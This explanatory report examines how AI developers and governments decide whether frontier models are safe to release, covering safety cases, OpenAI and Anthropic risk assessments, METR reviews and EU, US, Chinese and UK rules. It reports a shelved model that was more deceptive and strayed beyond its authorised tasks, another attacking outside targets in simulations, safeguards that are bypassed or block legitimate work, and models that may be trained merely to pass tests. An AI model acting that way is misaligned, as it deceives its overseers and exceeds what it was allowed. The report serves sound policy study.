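The decision that the safeguards were sufficient is much harder to check. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so about one request in twelve still got past the model itself. OpenAI had further protections, including programs that screen requests and tighter limits on who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The announcement gives no pass mark and no estimate of how often an attacker would get past all the protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that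 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor on simulated coding tasks, but it gives no pass mark for that comparison either.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI can argue that it kept to the rule, because it paused work and tightened security before resuming its largest training run on 28 August. But it set out what Critical safeguards must cover before release in the same announcement that declared Astra's sufficient, so outsiders had no chance to compare the results with a standard written beforehand.

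The safeguards can also hinder ordinary users. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, warning that they may sometimes stop legitimate work. Some of that work involves finding and fixing the flaws that attackers would use, so stricter safeguards don't always make the world safer.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails on behaviour

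On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

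The High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do, so a model doesn't cross one by being deceptive. In the 2025 framework, a model's tendencies matter mainly when OpenAI assesses the safeguards. For example, OpenAI can argue that a highly capable model is safe by showing that it reliably follows instructions, but GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior evidently weakened that argument.

The same rate of misbehaviour also matters more as models become more capable. If a model exceeds its instructions in one session in 10,000, and people run a million sessions a day, there will be 100 incidents a day. The company might tolerate these while it works on a fix if the model can do little more than send a badly judged email, but even one might be too many if the model can break into well-protected computers.

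OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence that its tests affect its decisions than any number of releases, because a company that ignored its tests would also release models. However, outsiders don't know what standard the model failed or by how much. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the report. If developers train a model until it passes the tests its predecessor failed, they may only have taught it to pass those tests, so passing is much stronger evidence when some of the tests are new.

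### What goes into a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the decision. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. Several other industries have since adopted it, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged AI developers to do the same. In the UK AISI report *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that the method can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers.

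The main part of the case is a claim about the system, together with the context in which the claim should hold. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also records doubts, or reasons the argument might fail. Here is a fragment for the symptom chatbot, with invented numbers.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer people with an emergency will stay at home if the company releases the app than if it doesn't |
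| Context | Adults in one country who write in English about their own symptoms; 20,000 emergencies a year; the current version of the language model |
| Argument | The app keeps people at home only if it misses their emergency and they follow its advice, so multiplying the two rates gives the share who stay |
| Evidence | 12 misses in 1,000 written emergencies, which puts the miss rate below 2% with 95% confidence; a trial in which 40% of users followed mistaken advice to rest; a survey suggesting that 300 of the 20,000 would stay at home without the app |
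| Doubts | The written cases include nobody too confused to describe the symptoms clearly; some users may ignore correct advice to go to hospital |

With a miss rate of 2%, the number of people who stay at home because of the app is

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 160

This is well below 300, so the claim seems true. But it is false if one emergency in ten comes from a confused person and the chatbot misses half of those, as in the earlier example. The miss rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, and 544 people stay at home.

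A reviewer who saw only the test score would have no reason to ask about confused patients, but with the safety case she can see that doubts about them would overturn its conclusion. She can then ask the company to test the chatbot on such patients or have it refer them to a nurse. The fragment covers only one hazard, and a full safety case would need similar arguments about overdoses, children and other hazards.

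A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed AI safety case for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks directly on test evidence, without explaining why those tests would be enough.

### Do safety cases invite wishful thinking?

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed a serious design flaw that allowed fuel to leak onto a very hot pipe. The people who wrote the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years,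 so they treated the work as a formality. They left open about 40% of the hazards they listed.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that a team that has to show a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias. It will tend to look for evidence of safety, accept it readily, and stop when it has enough. Analysts who set out to find how the system could cause an accident have a reason to keep looking. The Nimrod safety case seems a clear example of this bias, and an AI company with a release date to meet has at least as strong a motive to be satisfied early.

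Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that their authors would think about danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. Some AI researchers have since proposed that reviewers read the safety case alongside a risk case, in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous. This is probably a better remedy for confirmation bias than a new name, because the second team's job is to look for danger. It works only if that team has the time and access to build a serious argument.

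A developer that wants to release its model will be biased with or without a safety case. Writing the argument down at least gives critics something specific to attack, as the chatbot example shows. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

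### What AI developers left out

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Safety engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Work on AI safety cases mostly concerns release, when the developer tries to show that a finished model does nothing dangerous in tests. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the safety case.

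For a language model, the earlier decisions would include whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but whose reasoning people can't follow. Feakins and colleagues also find too little of the formal risk assessment that should support a safety case. Without it, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

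The criticism is fair, but evidence from development is less informative for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate how much load a thicker wing spar will bear, but nobody can calculate how removing a set of documents from the training data will change a model's behaviour, so the developer still has to test the result. A record of development decisions would still help a reviewer, for example by showing that the developer had trained a model on the same scenarios it later used to test it.

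OpenAI has moved in this direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model now had to pass one review before staff could use it outside research and another before release. Given the doubts OpenAI had expressed seven weeks earlier, its safety cases are unlikely to be as rigorous as an aircraft maker's.

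### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports rely less on thresholds and more on an overall argument about risk. They grew out of a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

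The Risk Report of August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence might still support "very low". The report also discusses some of the company's own practices. Headings in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mention training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. Publishing this information makes the report more believable, but it also gives readers a reason to doubt arguments that depend on Anthropic's procedures always working.

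This is a largely qualitative risk assessment. Assessors can describe how a model could cause a catastrophe and explain why each way seems unlikely, but "low" is hard to compare with a limit. Readers can't tell whether the change from "very low" means that the risk doubled or grew tenfold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk and restore the commitments to pause that it has weakened. Exact probabilities for an unprecedented catastrophe would be mostly guesswork, but broad bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues would at least show what words like "low" mean.

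On 20 October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review of the section on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But METR thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

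An assessment is weak evidence if it would probably have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and the company's methods would produce a "low" rating 90% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. A "low" rating then raises the odds that the risk is low from 4 to 1 to about 5.1 to 1 (4 × 0.9/0.7), so the reader's confidence increases only from 80% to 84%. These numbers are invented, but they show how METR could agree with the conclusion and still find the argument for it inadequate.

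An argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough also stops working once a more capable model arrives. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its confidence had until then come from its models' limitations. With Astra, it could no longer make that argument about cyberattacks and had to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour. METR considered the risk from Anthropic's models low, but not because of the evidence about their safeguards and behaviour. If the models' capabilities keep growing, Anthropic will have to rely more and more on that evidence, which METR found the least convincing part of its argument.

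### Who judges the evidence

The people who know a model best work for the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can see all the evidence and ask for more, but its members are company leaders, and top leadership can overrule its recommendations. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. This would make it harder to release a model over the group's objections, but the group wouldn't be independent, because its members would still work for OpenAI.

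A company can also reorganise the staff who prepare the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The timing was awkward either way, because a few weeks later the company had to decide whether Astra was Critical.

Outside reviewers have less to gain from a release, but they depend on the company for information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials, and METR also commented on what the company planned to remove from the public version. Readers need such comments because they can't judge the importance of text they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta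 and OpenAI use internally, states that, with a few marked exceptions, its conclusions don't rely on important information that readers can't see. In October, however, the withheld material led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reviewers can help developers improve a report as well as assess it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. The second version anticipated revisions to the public report, which METR expected Anthropic to make. But these reviews tend to arrive late. METR's October verdict came three months after the end of the period it covered, too late to affect releases already made, though it could influence later decisions.

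METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that a reviewer can be frank about a company that gives it access. But METR agreed that the risk was low and Anthropic didn't have to withdraw anything, so this was not an especially hard test. A reviewer who found a high risk days before a launch would come under far more pressure, and a company could choose a more agreeable reviewer next time. Formal independence also achieves little if the reviewer doesn't do the work. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed the case without reading the reports.

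Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for months, could watch decisions being made and ask for documents that nobody thought to send to a reviewer. They might also come to share the company's assumptions. For this reason, the NRC, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power site, moves them on after seven years at most. The NRC pays the inspectors itself and can order a reactor to shut down. An assessor invited into an AI company might learn just as much, but couldn't delay a release unless the company had agreed beforehand to wait for the assessor's approval.

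## What do governments require before release?

Most governments that regulate AI require developers to assess a system's risks before release, but few specify how safe the system has to be. The developer usually chooses the tests, the pass mark and the acceptable level of risk. China is the main exception, with a standard that sets pass rates for chatbots. The table covers rules that apply across industries and older rules for medical devices, cars and aircraft.

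| Rule | What it covers | Evidence required | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products | Risk management, and tests against metrics fixed beforehand | The provider, guided by technical standards |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Models that could cause harm across the EU | Model evaluations and an assessment of systemic risk | The developer |
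| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers | A published safety framework and risk assessments | The developer |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative AI services for the public | Answers to banks of test questions | The standard |
| US voluntary framework | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Classified government tests | The National Security Agency |

### High-risk systems in the EU

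The EU's AI Act combines risk assessment and engineering testing more fully than the other rules. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable. The article also requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on sale. Under Article 15, the system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

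The symptom chatbot would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients. The company would have to write down its 98% target before running the 2,000 cases. The Act doesn't set this number, so the company could choose 90%. But with 20,000 emergencies a year, that would allow 2,000 misses instead of 400, and the company would have to explain in its risk assessment why that many were acceptable, which would be harder to defend.

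Before selling the system, the provider also needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system and its paperwork meet the Act's requirements. Providers do this check themselves for most of the listed uses, but an outside body must do it for some biometric systems and many regulated products.

European standards committees are supposed to turn these general duties into specific ones, and a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The committees fell behind, and the EU postponed the duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the chatbot's maker could sell it in the EU without meeting Articles 9 and 15, though it would still have to follow any applicable medical device rules.

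### The Code of Practice for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses one if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the postponement didn't affect them.

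The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

A signatory starts by identifying risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared, but the Code requires it to assess manipulation.

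The company then analyses each risk by collecting general evidence such as incident records, running evaluations, building a risk model, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and monitoring the model after release. It compares the results with acceptance criteria it has written itself, usually defined as levels of capability, and leaves a safety margin for error. If it judges the risk acceptable, it can release the model. It sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. The Code also asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find anyone qualified.

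The risk model is the least settled part. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts disagree about which methods qualify. Suppose one company multiplies attackers, attempts, success rates and losses, as Murray and colleagues do, and estimates a 2% annual chance of a major cyberattack. Another describes three scenarios and rates the risk "medium". The Code allows both formats. The AI Office couldn't tell from the two reports which model was more dangerous, and would find it hard to prove that either company had fallen short of the state of the art.

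There is a reasonable case for leaving the term open, because risk modelling for AI is so new that a method written into the Code in 2025 might already be out of date. But the AI Office could ask every company to assess a few common scenarios against the same baseline, without prescribing how to calculate the risk. Its staff could then at least compare the results.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law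 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

No state official has to approve the assessment before release, but the law allows a company to be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. The threat of fines makes companies less likely to quietly abandon their promises under commercial pressure. It also gives them a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break.

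New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban. The ban would have required courts to judge whether a risk was acceptable, whereas the amended law mostly requires them to judge whether a company followed its own published commitments.

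Neither law would do much about the symptom chatbot. Its maker doesn't train large models, and even if the chatbot missed hundreds of heart attacks over a year, they wouldn't together count as one incident.

### China's question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, is much closer to a conventional product test. It is formally a recommended standard, but providers of public chatbots must register with the authorities, who use the standard to judge applications. It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion and ethnic discrimination to inaccurate answers from medical services. Providers must prepare three banks of questions and test their systems on samples from each.

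| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank prevents a provider from passing by refusing everything sensitive. It includes questions on topics such as China's politics and history, which a cautious provider might otherwise block altogether.

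Fixed pass rates make the result easy to check, but with samples this small, a service can pass by luck. A service that refuses only 93% of forbidden questions overall would still reach the required 285 refusals out of 300 about one time in ten. If its provider drew three fresh samples and reported the best result, the service would have about a 27% chance of passing (1 − 0.9³).

The pass rate also has no clear connection with harm. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass, whether those answers were mildly rude or told people with heart attacks to rest. Because the question banks test the content of answers, testers learn little from them about whether an agent could break into a computer. China's standard is therefore narrower than the EU's Code, but it produces a much more definite result.

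### Testing by the US government

The US has no general law that requires tests before release, so the government relies on agreements with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for abilities that matter to national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic already had them. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

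President Trump added a second process on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to create classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

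On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had to suspend both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and public access returned the next day.

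Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards apparently triggered the decision to withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. The report was evidence that a safeguard could fail. To judge whether that justified withdrawal, officials also needed to know how much the bypass helped attackers who could already use other models, and how much additional harm was acceptable.

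Anthropic has since proposed a scale that would score such bypasses on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily others could find them. This is a small risk assessment, and a government could set a threshold on the scale. However, Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so officials would be judging these companies by a scale the companies wrote themselves.

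### Is the framework really voluntary?

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June because the Trump administration asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July.

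*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that developers now need permission in practice. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* supports its view, describing reports that companies need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

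Both descriptions could be accurate. No law requires OpenAI to wait for clearance, but the government had just shut off a rival's model, so refusing would have been a big risk. Developers also don't all face the same pressure. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models (those anyone can download), including advanced Chinese ones.

The US government has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework on time, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. That month, the government agreed to give documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, but it later declined to hand over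 key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out.

### What government tests cover and leave out

Government testers have some advantages over a company's own staff. They have no product to sell, and some can use classified knowledge of how attackers work. NIST notes that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes a low score more reassuring.

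The tests cover only a small part of what could go wrong. The executive order's benchmarks concern hacking, and CAISI's work concerns national security more broadly. Neither is designed to check whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice or a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, towards security. It adds that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

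Thirty days is long enough to run benchmarks and attack the safeguards, but too short for a study like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which novices worked for eight weeks. A government that wanted such evidence would have to start the study on an earlier version of the model and then argue that the result still applied to the final one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for funding. Agencies would still make the final decision. This seems a modest and workable improvement, though the centres depend on defence funding and might be reluctant to contradict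 the agencies that provide it.

Secrecy is partly justified, because a published benchmark of hacking methods could help attackers and let developers train for the test. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark, or at least whether a model passed, which a hospital could use when choosing a model. Even CAISI may disclose less than before. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June that the unit's ability to share findings with the public was in doubt.

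### Britain's access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute has tested many leading models before release, but no British law requires developers to submit them. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

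The US administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

A second government's tests are useful because they can find what others missed. The British institute's simulated exercises showed GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacking outside targets, which OpenAI's own hacking test had not shown. The September dispute showed that Britain could lose this evidence even if neither the institute nor the developer wanted that.

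### Independent verification organisations

Several American states want private bodies to do some of this work. A government licenses these bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws passed by October 2026. California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate such organisations but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five, and companies that pass verification can use the result in their defence in civil lawsuits.

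Illinois has the strictest requirements. From 2028, large developers there must have financially independent auditors audit them for catastrophic risk every year. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require licensed organisations to assess the largest developers twice a year.

Kalkar and colleagues think these plans concentrate too much on large developers and catastrophes. A company might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular version, purpose and group of users, and to lapse when any of these changes. Their organisations evaluate AI and could get more work if the plans covered more developers and risks, but the argument fits the case of Epic's sepsis model, whose performance varied greatly between hospitals.

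A verifier could check the symptom chatbot against its 98% target. There are no agreed requirements for a general-purpose model, so an auditor may be able to check little more than whether the developer followed its own framework. Licensing auditors makes them more independent, but they still need agreed requirements to check the model against.

Evaluators can also lack access to the records they need. In Michigan, state auditors examined an algorithm used by the unemployment agency, but the agency depended on an outside developer for the data and couldn't supply complete records in time. Kalkar and colleagues recommend allowing verifiers to find that the evidence is insufficient. A company would then gain less by withholding information, since it couldn't pass because of missing records. They also want an arbitrator to settle disputes over access.

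A verifier has a conflict of interest if the company it evaluates pays it, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying verifiers from a separate fund. Some ties to developers would remain, because few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them share friends, former employers and assumptions with the developers' staff.

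### What enforcement has shown

There is little evidence so far of how these requirements work in practice. The European Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art". The EU's duties for high-risk systems and the Illinois audits haven't started.

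An early dispute in California shows how hard it is to enforce a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the law. To win, he would have had to prove what the framework meant, rather than that the model was dangerous.

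Regulators can prove more easily that a risk assessment is missing than that it is poor, as in the case of TikTok, which launched its rewards app in the EU without one. It is also easy to prove that a system missed a numerical threshold. A Chinese regulator can reject a chatbot that refuses only 90% of the forbidden questions without having to show that anyone would be harmed. European regulators may eventually be able to do something similar with high-risk systems by comparing a provider's results with the thresholds it wrote down beforehand.

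In the quickest action so far, the Commerce Department used export law to stop the use of Fable 5 three days after its release and kept it off the market for more than two weeks. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to make such orders temporary, require the government to disclose them, and let developers challenge them in court, where officials would have to produce their evidence.
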